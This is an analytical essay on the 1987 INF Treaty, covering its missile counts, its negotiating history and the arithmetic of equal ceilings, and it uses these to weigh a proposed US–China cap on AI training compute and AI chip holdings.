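# Equal Terms, Unequal Cuts: The 1987 INF Treaty and What It Implies for a US–China Cap on AI Computing Power

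## The missiles, the treaty and limits on AI computing power

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The rule was the same for both countries, but the Soviet Union had more missiles to destroy. By May 1991, when the last missile was gone, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) on the treaty.

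Some researchers now propose that the United States and China agree to limit the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). These two countries also start from unequal positions, so an identical limit would probably require one to give up more than the other. In the INF Treaty, a government signed an agreement that required it to give up more than the other side, and carried it out.

### The missiles

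In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the RSD-10 Pioneer, a missile that NATO called the SS-20. It was a ballistic missile, which means that a rocket engine drives it upward and burns out, and the warheads then fall to their targets along an arc. It had a range of about 5,000 kilometres and could launch from almost anywhere its truck could drive, according to *RSD-10 Pioneer (SS-20)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. The most common version carried three nuclear warheads that could each strike a different target. The missiles it replaced, the SS-4 and SS-5, had one warhead each and were slow to launch because they used liquid fuel.

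The SS-20 could reach any point in Europe from Soviet territory, but not the continental United States. This was a problem for West European governments because they relied on American intercontinental weapons for protection and were not certain that Washington would use them in response to a limited attack on Europe (*The Euromissile Showdown*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2020).

NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed on a response in Brussels on 12 December 1979. They announced in their communiqué (NATO, 1979) that the United States would station 572 new single-warhead missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. The ministers also backed an American offer to negotiate limits on such missiles, provided the limits were equal, a condition the two sides would argue over for years. The plan was called the dual-track decision because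 it combined new weapons with an offer of talks. The first missiles would not arrive until late 1983, so Moscow had about four years to negotiate a deal to prevent their deployment.

The Pershing II had a range of about 1,800 kilometres, enough to hit the western Soviet Union from bases in West Germany. Its speed alarmed Moscow. Soviet officials and Western peace campaigners put the flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's military experts calculated 15 to 20. *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, a history of the treaty by Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, traces the gap to Soviet-bloc warning systems, which could confirm a launch only about ten minutes after it. If that is right, both figures may describe the same flight, the longer measured from launch and the shorter from when Soviet commanders would have known about it.

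The cruise missile, by contrast, was a small pilotless jet that flew to its target on wings. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *General Dynamics/McDonnell Douglas BGM-109G Gryphon* lists a speed of about 500 miles an hour and a range of about 1,500 miles, so a full-range flight would have taken about three hours. Its advantage was that it crossed hostile territory at about 50 feet, where radar had trouble detecting it.

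### From the first offer to the American exit

President Ronald Reagan made the first offer, known as the "zero option", on 18 November 1981. The United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled every SS-20, SS-4 and SS-5. Talks began in Geneva on 30 November but produced no agreement over the next two years. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles were arriving in Europe.

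The two governments agreed in January 1985 to try again, and formal talks resumed that March, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. A US Department of Defense summary gives the steps that followed. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to limit each side to 100 warheads, with none in Europe. In February 1987 the Soviet Union announced that it would sign an agreement on these missiles without waiting for a deal on long-range weapons or missile defence. On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev accepted what negotiators called global double zero, under which neither country would have any intermediate-range or shorter-range missiles in Europe or Asia.

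Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. Its central rule required each country to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. After that, neither could possess, produce or flight-test such a missile again.

The text in the American Presidency Project's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1987) divides the banned weapons at 1,000 kilometres. Missiles that flew farther than that were "intermediate-range", and those between 500 and 1,000 kilometres were "shorter-range". The ban covered deployed missiles, which stood at operational bases, and also non-deployed ones, which were elsewhere, for instance in storage or under repair. A country therefore could not satisfy it by moving missiles from a base to a warehouse. These are the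 types that the two countries destroyed:

| Missile | Owner | Treaty class | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | Intermediate-range | Mobile ballistic missile, usually three warheads, 5,000 km |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | Intermediate-range | Older ballistic missiles, one warhead each, 2,000 and 4,000 km |
| SSC-X-4 | Soviet Union | Intermediate-range | Cruise missile, tested but never deployed |
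| SS-12 and SS-23 | Soviet Union | Shorter-range | Ballistic missiles |
| Pershing II | United States | Intermediate-range | Mobile ballistic missile, one warhead, 1,800 km |
| BGM-109G | United States | Intermediate-range | The ground-launched cruise missile, one warhead, 2,500 km |
| Pershing IA | United States | Shorter-range | Ballistic missile, forerunner of the Pershing II |

The treaty did not cover missiles on aircraft, ships or submarines, and each side could remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles and use them in other weapons. Gassert and his co-authors put the destroyed missiles at 3 to 4 per cent of the two countries' nuclear arsenals. So the Soviet Union accepted the larger cut within one class of weapon but kept the rest of its nuclear forces.

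Both countries finished the destruction on time. The United States eliminated its last ground-launched cruise missile on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II on 6 May, and the Soviet Union eliminated its last SS-20 on 12 May, according to *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), a status report by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that sent inspectors to the Soviet sites.

The ban itself had no end date and lasted another 28 years. Russia and other successor states had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations under it. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the ban with a new cruise missile. Russia denied this and made counter-accusations. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

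### Computing power as something to limit

"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training creates a system by having a computer process huge quantities of data and adjust the system's internal numbers until its output improves. Nearly all of this happens on AI chips, specialised processors that do many simple calculations at once. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

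The FLOP in a training run depend on the number of chips, their speed, how long they run and how much of their speed goes into useful work. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) operations a second at a precision common in training. If half of that speed is useful, 1,000 H100s would need about 23 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and 16 would need about four years.

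A compute cap is an agreed maximum on some measure of AI computing power. It could limit the number of chips a country holds, the combined speed of those chips, or the FLOP that go into any one training run. A limit on chips held works much like the missile ban, because a country above the limit has to get rid of hardware. A limit on the size of training runs leaves the hardware in place and restricts how its owners may use it.

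The most detailed recent proposal relies mainly on the latter kind of limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much more capable than humans could wipe out humanity, and their plan is accordingly strict. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would have covered models already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 at 2025 prices) outside a monitored facility. The four-year figure above may explain why the plan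 allows that many, although the same 16 chips could pass the lower threshold in about two weeks.

The United States already restricts compute through export controls. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to supply China with the most advanced AI chips or much of the equipment for making them. The rules also apply to some foreign companies, because their products depend on American technology. Washington has since tightened the controls at some points and loosened them at others. Unlike a joint cap, the controls let Washington restrict China's purchases without accepting a limit on its own computing power. Washington could offer China looser controls, or "chip relief", as part of a wider deal.

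### Why people compare chips with missiles

The comparison with arms control rests mostly on verification. An agreement between rivals who distrust each other has to limit something that each can check on the other's territory. Chips are physical objects, so they suit this better than software, which anyone can copy and hide. Scher and his co-authors argue that checking is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, advanced AI development needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can make them. Under their plan, governments would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections, and then track new ones from the factory. INF Treaty inspectors similarly counted missiles at declared sites and kept watch outside former missile factories.

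The comparison fails in at least two ways. An SS-20 had no civilian use, so when one was destroyed the Soviet economy lost only the money already spent on it. The chips that train an advanced AI system can also run ordinary commercial services, so a country that gives up the chips loses those services too.

The other problem is that a fixed compute limit allows more capable AI over time, whereas a missile with a range of 5,000 kilometres in 1987 still had that range in 1990. Scher and his colleagues use an estimate that better methods have been cutting the FLOP needed to reach a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could match one that took 27 times as much computing three years earlier. Their plan therefore restricts some AI research as well as computing power. The INF Treaty simply banned a class of missile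 and had no equivalent restriction on research.

### Equal terms and unequal costs

The missile ban and a compute cap are both common ceilings, meaning a single maximum that applies to both sides. The missile treaty set it at zero. The side that has more when the ceiling takes effect has to give up more, even though the terms are identical. A common ceiling sounds fair, and a negotiator can defend it at home in a single sentence, but can it be acceptable to the side that gives up more?

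The answer depends partly on what counts as a loss. Suppose the households on a street agree to keep no more than one car each. One family owns three and has to sell two. Another owns one and had been saving for a second, which it now will not buy. The first family has taken a present cut, giving up something it already has, while the second has accepted forgone growth, giving up something it would otherwise have acquired. Counting only the cars sold would miss the second family's loss.

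Under Reagan's first offer, in 1981, Moscow would dismantle about 600 missiles with 1,100 warheads, and NATO would drop its plan for 572 missiles that would not be operational for at least two years. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan missile offer ‘made in good faith’*, a news report from that week, called the NATO plans "somewhat shaky". A senior American official thought the exchange eminently fair, while the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed it as propaganda. Both were weighing existing missiles against planned ones, whose value depends on how likely one thinks they are to be deployed.

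By 1987 the exchange had changed, because the United States had built and deployed missiles of its own and would have to destroy them. The totals of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles include only existing missiles. They leave out planned ones, such as the 208 additional cruise missiles that the United States gave up deploying in Europe, by the Arms Control Association's count.

With AI chips, forgone growth is likely to be a larger share of what each country gives up, since both are still adding computing power quickly. The plan by Scher and his colleagues would leave existing chips intact, so there would be no destroyed hardware to compare. Chip owners would still lose the right to use them for the largest training runs, which is a kind of present cut, and both countries would forgo the more capable systems they had expected to build. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that the burden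 would be uneven, listing among the plan's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI".

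## How a ban on both sides cut one side twice as much

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States because it owned about that many more of the kind the treaty banned. The size of the gap depended on which missile ranges the negotiators chose to ban. If they had set the lower limit at 1,000 kilometres instead of 500, the Soviet Union would have destroyed only 212 more.

### What the treaty banned

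The treaty listed the existing missile types by name and set rules for new ones. It defined the range of a new ballistic missile as the greatest distance its owner had flown it in tests, and the range of a new cruise missile as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. If one missile of a type fell within the limits, so did every other missile of that type, according to the text published by the American Presidency Project. A country therefore could not keep some of them by promising to fly them shorter distances.

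The ban also applied whatever the missile carried, so missiles with conventional explosives had to be eliminated along with nuclear ones. The two governments agreed in notes exchanged in May 1988 that a weapon meant any warhead, mechanism or device designed to damage or destroy a target, including kinds not yet invented. The notes are reproduced in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had wanted to keep some non-nuclear missiles, but Reagan overruled him, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

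The treaty counted stored missiles as well as those at bases, so it also needed a rule for missiles in pieces. If a country stored a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a complete missile. For a cruise missile, the airframe counted as a complete missile.

Both countries also had to destroy their launchers, mostly large trucks, and much of the related equipment, such as the shelters for SS-20 launchers and the fuel tanks for the SS-4. A launcher that had ever held or fired a banned missile counted as a launcher for that missile, even if it could fire something else. By the State Department's count, the Soviet Union destroyed 5,439 items of all kinds and the United States 2,332.

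Russian leaders later criticised the treaty's exemption for missiles launched from aircraft, ships and submarines. A navy could test a sea-launched cruise missile from land if it used a fixed launcher reserved for tests. Missiles built solely to shoot down objects in flight were also exempt, and each country could keep up to 35 launchers for research rockets. Each could also keep 15 of its banned missiles for display after disabling them.

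The treaty also did not cover allies' missiles. West Germany had 72 Pershing IAs, and several Soviet allies had shorter-range missiles of Soviet types. Wolfgang Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how these governments later decided on their own to destroy them. The totals of 846 and 1,846 therefore exclude these missiles.

Both countries could keep their nuclear warheads, and Richter notes that the treaty had no provisions for counting or dismantling them. Crews removed the warheads and guidance equipment before the missiles reached the destruction sites. The two countries gave up a means of delivering warheads from the ground over a certain range.

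### What each side declared and destroyed

Along with the treaty, the two governments signed a data memorandum listing what each held on 1 November 1987. The table compares those figures with the number of missiles each country later destroyed. It includes a May 1988 correction that added six missiles to the American list.

| Missiles | United States | Soviet Union | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
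| **Declared for 1 November 1987** | | | |
| Intermediate-range, deployed | 429 | 470 | 41 |
| Intermediate-range, non-deployed | 266 | 356 | 90 |
| Shorter-range, deployed | 0 | 387 | 387 |
| Shorter-range, non-deployed | 170 | 539 | 369 |
| Tested but never deployed (SSC-X-4) | 0 | 84 | 84 |
| Total declared | 865 | 1,836 | 971 |
| **Destroyed by May 1991** | | | |
| Intermediate-range | 677 | 889 | 212 |
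| Shorter-range | 169 | 957 | 788 |
| Total destroyed | 846 | 1,846 | 1,000 |

The two countries had nearly the same number of deployed intermediate-range missiles, the weapons that had caused the crisis. Most of the gap, 788 of the 1,000 missiles, came from the shorter-range class. The United States had none of these at its bases. Its 170 old Pershing IAs were in a depot in Pueblo, Colorado, which held 162, and at an ammunition plant in Texas, which held eight. The Soviet Union had 387 at bases, including 146 in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 539 at four storage sites.

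The negotiators brought this class under the ban only in 1987, after Gorbachev offered to give it up. Even then, the SS-23 was in dispute. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet side put its range at 400 kilometres, which would have placed it outside the treaty. But the Soviet Union destroyed 239 SS-23s. Without them, the gap between the two sides' cuts would have been 761 missiles.

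Few people outside the two governments could have predicted these totals. At the time of the signing, the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* listed 20 SS-23s and 110 to 120 SS-12s, while Moscow declared 926 shorter-range missiles. The newspaper drew on American official and research sources, and its figures for deployed SS-20s and Pershing IIs were fairly close. Its list implied that the Soviet Union would destroy about 325 more missiles than the United States. Observers could estimate the number of missiles at bases, but stored missiles were much harder to see.

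### Why the two sets of figures differ

The treaty required each country to update its list as of 1 June 1988, the day the ban took effect. Holdings had changed in the seven months since the original lists, and the number of missiles destroyed follows the updated ones. The first column below combines the totals by class with the site lists in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the data memorandum, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*.

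| Missile | Warheads each | Declared | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | 1 | 253 | 234 |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | 1 | 442 | 443 |
| Pershing IA | 1 | 170 | 169 |
| SS-20 | 3 | 650 | 654 |
| SS-4 | 1 | 170 | 149 |
| SS-5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| SSC-X-4 | 1 | 84 | 80 |
| SS-12 | 1 | 726 | 718 |
| SS-23 | 1 | 200 | 239 |

In July 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the United States had already used up 19 Pershing IIs and one Pershing IA, exactly the numbers missing from the American totals. According to the newspaper, both countries had disposed of missiles in the weeks after the treaty took effect, mainly by firing them on test ranges with dummy warheads. For its first six months the treaty allowed each country to destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them, as Richter notes, but the other side's inspectors had the right to watch. Soviet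 inspectors did not see the first American missile destroyed until 8 September, according to a report kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The American launches therefore probably took place before the treaty took effect on 1 June, which would explain why the updated list, and so the final total, left these missiles out.

The number of American cruise missiles rose by one, although the same news item reported that two had been destroyed. Two factories had held 100 of these missiles in November, so the United States may have finished a few more before the ban began.

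The main Soviet change was in the SS-23 count, which rose from 200 to 239. The treaty did not forbid production until June 1988, so Soviet factories may have kept delivering the missiles. Or the first list may have been incomplete. Each government vouched only for its own figures when it signed the memorandum, and inspectors did not begin checking them until July 1988.

None of these changes affects the overall picture much. The gap was 971 missiles on the declared figures and 1,000 on the final ones.

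### The ratio depends on the unit

The Soviet Union destroyed 2.2 times as many missiles as the United States. The number of missiles is a crude measure of the cuts, though. An SS-20 in its launch canister weighed 42.7 tonnes and could carry three warheads, while an American cruise missile in its canister weighed 1.7 tonnes and carried one.

The treaty counted every missile as carrying the maximum number of warheads for its type. The Soviet Union had 405 deployed SS-20s, with three warheads each, and 65 deployed SS-4s, with one each. That made 1,280 warheads, compared with 429 for the United States. The Soviet Union therefore had about three times as many warheads, even though the two sides had almost the same number of missiles.

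| What is counted | United States | Soviet Union | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed intermediate-range missiles | 429 | 470 | 1.1 |
| Intermediate-range missiles destroyed | 677 | 889 | 1.3 |
| All deployed missiles | 429 | 857 | 2.0 |
| All missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 | 2.2 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 | 2.9 |
| Warheads on deployed intermediate-range missiles | 429 | 1,280 | 3.0 |
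| Warheads that all destroyed missiles could carry | 846 | 3,154 | 3.7 |
| Shorter-range missiles destroyed | 169 | 957 | 5.7 |

Launchers give a higher ratio than missiles partly because an American cruise missile launcher held four missiles, while an SS-20 launcher held one.

The figure of 3,154 may overstate the number of actual warheads, because it counts what the destroyed Soviet missiles could have carried, and many of the stored ones may have had no warheads of their own. SIPRI's *Nuclear weapons*, a survey from a Stockholm peace research institute, estimated that the treaty covered about 4 per cent of the world's 55,000 nuclear weapons, or roughly 2,200. That is close to the 2,096 warheads that both countries' deployed missiles could carry, and far below the 4,000 that all the destroyed missiles could have carried.

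The Soviet Union gave up more by every one of these measures. But a speaker could use official data to make the exchange look nearly even, by citing deployed intermediate-range missiles, or lopsided, by citing warheads. For military purposes, warheads on deployed missiles are probably the best guide, since they show how many targets each side could strike at short notice.

### The arithmetic of a common ceiling

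A country's present cut under a common ceiling is its existing stock minus the ceiling. If its stock is already at or below the ceiling, the cut is zero. With S for the stock and C for the ceiling:

present cut = S − C if S is greater than C, and otherwise 0

The INF Treaty set C at zero, so each country had to cut its whole stock. A different ceiling would have divided the cuts differently. In the spring of 1987, the plan under negotiation still let each side keep 100 warheads. In *INF Arms Control*, a speech that May, the Republican congressman Jack Kemp (1987) said the Soviet Union had 1,400 deployed intermediate-range warheads and the United States had 316. The table applies the formula to Kemp's figures.

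| Common ceiling | Soviet cut | American cut | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 (100%) | 316 (100%) | 1,084 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1,300 (93%) | 216 (68%) | 1,084 | 6.0 |
| 316 | 1,084 (77%) | 0 | 1,084 | none |
| 572 | 828 (59%) | 0 | 828 | none |

For any ceiling from 0 to 316 warheads, the Soviet Union gives up 1,084 more warheads than the United States, which is the difference between their starting stocks. This gap stays the same because each side must give up one more warhead whenever the ceiling drops by one.

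However, the ratio rises with the ceiling, because the American cut shrinks towards zero while the Soviet cut remains large. At a ceiling of 316, the United States would have cut nothing. Above that, it could have built more while the Soviet Union still had to cut, and a ceiling of 572 would have left room for NATO's entire deployment plan.

A complete ban therefore gives the most even ratio between the two sides' cuts of any common ceiling that requires the Soviet Union to cut. It is also the only such ceiling at which both sides lose the same share of what they have, because each loses all of it. A negotiator for the larger side who wanted the burdens to look as equal as possible would have preferred a ceiling of zero to one of 100.

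Kemp cited the ratio of more than six to one, which made the exchange look too good to refuse, but warned against relying on it. He argued that the Soviet Union could aim a small part of its intercontinental force at the same European targets. If so, counting warheads overstates Moscow's military loss. The objection is fair, and it applies to any comparison of this kind. The formula gives the amount of hardware each side loses, but how much that loss matters depends on what else each side can use for the same purpose.

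The ratio also depends on the date of the count. Kemp's figures give a ratio of 4.4 for a complete ban, but the official figures for that November, 1,280 and 429, give 3.0. Part of the drop comes from a difference in counting, since the November figure for the United States includes spare missiles. But the United States had also continued to deploy cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union may already have begun to withdraw some SS-20s. The data memorandum lists 29 of them and 68 launchers at Sarny in Ukraine, a site the Soviet Union had chosen for destroying them.

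### Counting the missiles each side had planned

The present cut leaves out forgone growth. For the United States, this can be measured against a definite plan, NATO's 1979 decision to deploy 572 missiles. The total loss under a ceiling is the planned stock minus the ceiling, and forgone growth is the part of that loss the country has not yet built.

By Kemp's figures, the United States had 316 of its 572 planned missiles in place in May 1987. A complete ban would have removed those and prevented the deployment of the other 256. If the Soviet Union had no plans to expand its force of 1,400 warheads, counting the undeployed American missiles as losses lowers the ratio of Soviet to American losses from 4.4 to 2.4. With a ceiling of 100, the ratio falls from 6.0 to 2.8.

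By November the United States had 364 missiles in operation: 108 Pershing IIs and 256 cruise missiles. This count excludes spares and 18 missiles at Molesworth, an English base that was not yet ready. Subtracting the 256 from the number of cruise missiles planned leaves 208, which is the Arms Control Association's figure for how many the United States gave up deploying. The Dutch base at Woensdrecht, for example, had received none.

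Adding those 208 to the 846 that the United States destroyed would count some missiles twice. The planned force needed 464 cruise missiles, and the United States destroyed 443, including many that had never reached a base. Some of these were presumably meant for Woensdrecht and the other unfinished sites. The treaty could therefore have stopped the United States from building as few as about 20 more cruise missiles, plus any spares it would have wanted.

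Each missile the United States deployed added to the number it would have to remove under a ban and reduced the number of planned missiles it would have to forgo, so the total it gave up stayed the same. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States gave up the same 572 missiles as it would have under Reagan's first offer, but by then 364 of them were at bases in Europe.

Soviet plans are harder to measure. The 36 SS-20s still in production at the Votkinsk factory are already in the Soviet total, because the data memorandum counted them as existing missiles. The Soviet Union had also built more than 80 SSC-X-4 cruise missiles but only six launchers for them. Kemp believed that it was already deploying this missile, although the memorandum lists it as never deployed. He also believed that it was flight-testing a successor to the SS-20. The treaty ended both programmes if they fell within its range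 limits. The more of these new missiles Moscow would otherwise have built, the further the ratio would rise above 2.4.

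## Which idea of equality the treaty adopted

The INF Treaty adopted the American idea of equality, which was the same limit for both countries. For most of the negotiations, the Soviet government argued that identical limits would be unequal. The United States had nuclear-armed allies and could station missiles close to Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union had no comparable position near the United States. The Soviet government accepted the American idea in stages, and the last stage owed a good deal to the US government's claim that it had a right to build missiles it did not have.

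### Equal numbers or equal danger

The American principle was "equal rights and limits", meaning that both superpowers would have the same ceiling and the same right to build up to it. NATO adopted this principle in 1979, along with a rule that the talks would cover only American and Soviet weapons, according to *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a history that staff at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote for the Senate.

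The best argument for counting only American and Soviet missiles is that a treaty binds only the countries that sign it. Washington could make promises about its own missiles but not about British or French ones. If Moscow were allowed to match the forces of all three countries combined, it would also be entitled to more than any one of them. Its allowance would grow whenever Britain or France built a new missile submarine.

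The Soviet principle was "equality and equal security", under which limits should offset every threat a side faces, including the weapons of its opponent's allies. One argument for this is that equal numbers of Pershing IIs and SS-20s left the two superpowers in unequal danger, since a Pershing II in West Germany could hit the Soviet Union but an SS-20 could not hit the continental United States. Another is that a missile aimed at a Soviet city was equally dangerous whether it was American or British.

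The disagreement was older than the SS-20. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014), a history of the negotiations, traces it to the first talks on long-range weapons, which began in 1969. American negotiators counted a weapon as "strategic" if it could reach one superpower from the territory of the other. Soviet negotiators counted any weapon that could strike either homeland, wherever it was based. In the early 1970s, the two sides were roughly equal by the American definition, but the United States was ahead by the Soviet one.

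Each definition favoured the government that proposed it. In October 1985 Moscow offered to halve both sides' strategic forces, counting every American weapon that could reach the Soviet Union but not the Soviet weapons that threatened only America's allies. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986), a primer hostile to the offer, gives the figures. Moscow counted 3,364 American missiles and aircraft and 2,504 Soviet ones. The American total included 1,149 shorter-reaching weapons, such as fighter-bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers. The Soviet total left out about 2,000 missiles and aircraft that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. If Washington had kept all 1,149 shorter-reaching weapons, it would have had room for only 531 intercontinental missiles and bombers, against 1,250 on the Soviet side.

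### What each principle would have counted

In the INF talks the argument was mainly over four groups of weapons.

| Weapons | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| British and French missiles | Leave them out, because neither country was a party | Count them on the Western side |
| Aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons | Deal with missiles first, then perhaps set equal US and Soviet limits | Count them, including those on American carriers |
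| SS-20s in Soviet Asia | Count them, because crews could move them west | Leave them out, because they faced American forces in the Pacific |
| West German Pershing IAs | Leave them out as an ally's missiles | Count at least their American-owned warheads |

Early in the talks, the Soviet delegation proposed limiting each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in or near Europe. By the Soviet count, Britain and France already had 162 missiles, which left 138 places for all the Western aircraft and any new American missiles. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a history by former American officials, concludes that the plan would have kept the new missiles out and forced the United States to withdraw aircraft as well.

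The two governments also disagreed about who controlled the British and French weapons. The Soviets said the weapons were at NATO's disposal and so ultimately under American control, while the Americans said Britain and France made their own decisions. The American answer was legally sound but did not address the Soviet concern, since an independent French missile could still hit Moscow.

The Soviet case had its own weakness. Soviet negotiators claimed that the two sides' medium-range forces in Europe were in balance when the talks began. During the talks, the Soviet Union deployed more than 100 additional SS-20 launchers with over 300 warheads, by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's count, but it still claimed a balance. Some of these launchers were in Asia, which Moscow considered a separate matter, but SS-20s were mobile and could hit parts of Europe from well east of the Urals.

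The Soviet missiles in Asia may also have been meant to counter China. Maynard Glitman, who led the American team from 1985, tried to discuss China with his Soviet counterparts and found only one general willing to talk about it. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections, Glitman said the conversation left him with the impression that the Soviets deeply feared China. If they did, they would have wanted missiles in Asia regardless of what the United States had there.

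### Why Washington insisted on equal numbers

The United States had tried unequal limits once, in the SALT I interim agreement of May 1972. It limited each side's launchers for intercontinental and submarine-based missiles to the number that side had or was building. This allowed the Soviet Union about 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710.

President Richard Nixon's government could reasonably defend these figures. They left out bombers, of which the United States had far more, and did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where it also led. The agreement set a Soviet advantage in one kind of weapon against American advantages in others, which comes close to the Soviet idea of equal security. But this defence was harder to explain than the criticism, because it depended on bombers and multiple warheads, while critics needed only the two totals.

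Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, led the attack. When Congress approved the agreement that September, it added Jackson's amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not cover shorter-range missiles. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and any president who accepted a lower limit for the United States could expect the same criticism that SALT I had drawn.

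American negotiators sought equal ceilings from then on. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed on 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers each. To get this agreement, Moscow stopped insisting on compensation for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Vigil argues that the failure to settle that grievance was central to the Soviet decision to deploy the SS-20. If so, the equal ceilings that satisfied Congress helped create the problem the INF talks had to solve.

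The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had instead written a ratio into its text. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the three largest navies. The reasoning was that Britain and the United States had to defend several oceans and Japan only one. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure, which they thought would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. Japan got 60 per cent and a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

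The bargain was militarily defensible for Japan, which was probably safer in its own waters than the ratio implied. The United States had also offered to scrap more ships than Japan. But many Japanese naval officers treated the ratio as an official statement of inferiority, and their resentment grew when the 1930 London treaty also limited Japan's cruisers. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the naval conference that followed, its delegates demanded a "common upper limit" for the largest navies, and in January 1936 they walked out when the other governments refused. By then Japan had other reasons to want a bigger fleet, including its expansion in China. Even so, the unequal ratio gave the treaty's opponents an argument that ordinary voters could follow.

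A common ceiling avoids that problem, because neither government has to sign a document that gives it the smaller number.

### From the zero option to 100 warheads

Reagan's zero option of November 1981 was the simplest form of equal rights and limits. It offered to give up planned American missiles in exchange for the elimination of existing Soviet ones. Critics soon charged that the administration had designed the offer to be refused.

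*Tainted Victory* (Mclean, 1992), a National War College paper, supports the charge, saying that the offer's backers in the Defense Department neither expected nor wanted Moscow to accept it. The leading backer was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who had worked for Senator Jackson in the 1970s. The State Department preferred what officials called "zero-plus", an equal limit somewhere above zero. The military chiefs leaned the same way until Perle threatened to reopen the question of limits on aircraft, which they wanted to keep out of the talks. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Reagan that the zero option was a mistake, and later wrote that its fatal flaw was that "it was not negotiable".

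Much of this evidence comes from the side that lost the argument, either Haig's memoirs or a journalist's account of what Haig's officials thought. Haig also wrote that the idea had been promoted by the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who had an obvious interest in keeping new missiles out of his country. Reagan kept zero as the preferred outcome in every later round and signed it when Moscow agreed. The charge is probably true of some of the officials who shaped the offer, but it is harder to support in Reagan's case.

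In the summer of 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, proposed a compromise without authority from Washington. During a walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, he suggested 75 launchers for each side in Europe and no more than 90 SS-20s in Asia. The United States could have deployed 300 cruise missiles, because each launcher held four, but no Pershing IIs. The Soviet Union could have kept 225 warheads on its European SS-20s. The two sides would have had equal numbers of launchers in Europe, and the United States would have had more warheads, but the American missiles would have been slow. Neither government accepted the proposal.

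In March 1983 the United States offered an interim agreement that would give both sides the same number of warheads worldwide, anywhere between zero and 572. Moscow would not name a figure. That autumn both governments proposed 420 warheads, but on opposite terms. In October the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to keep about 420 SS-20 warheads in Europe, to balance the roughly 420 that Moscow attributed to Britain and France, while the United States would have none there. In November Washington proposed 420 warheads worldwide for each side, leaving out the British and French forces.

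The Soviet side also floated what Bohlen and colleagues call an "equal reductions" plan, in which Moscow would give up 572 warheads and the United States would give up its 572 planned missiles. Under this third idea of equality, the cuts would have been the same size, but the United States would have ended with zero and the Soviet Union with several hundred.

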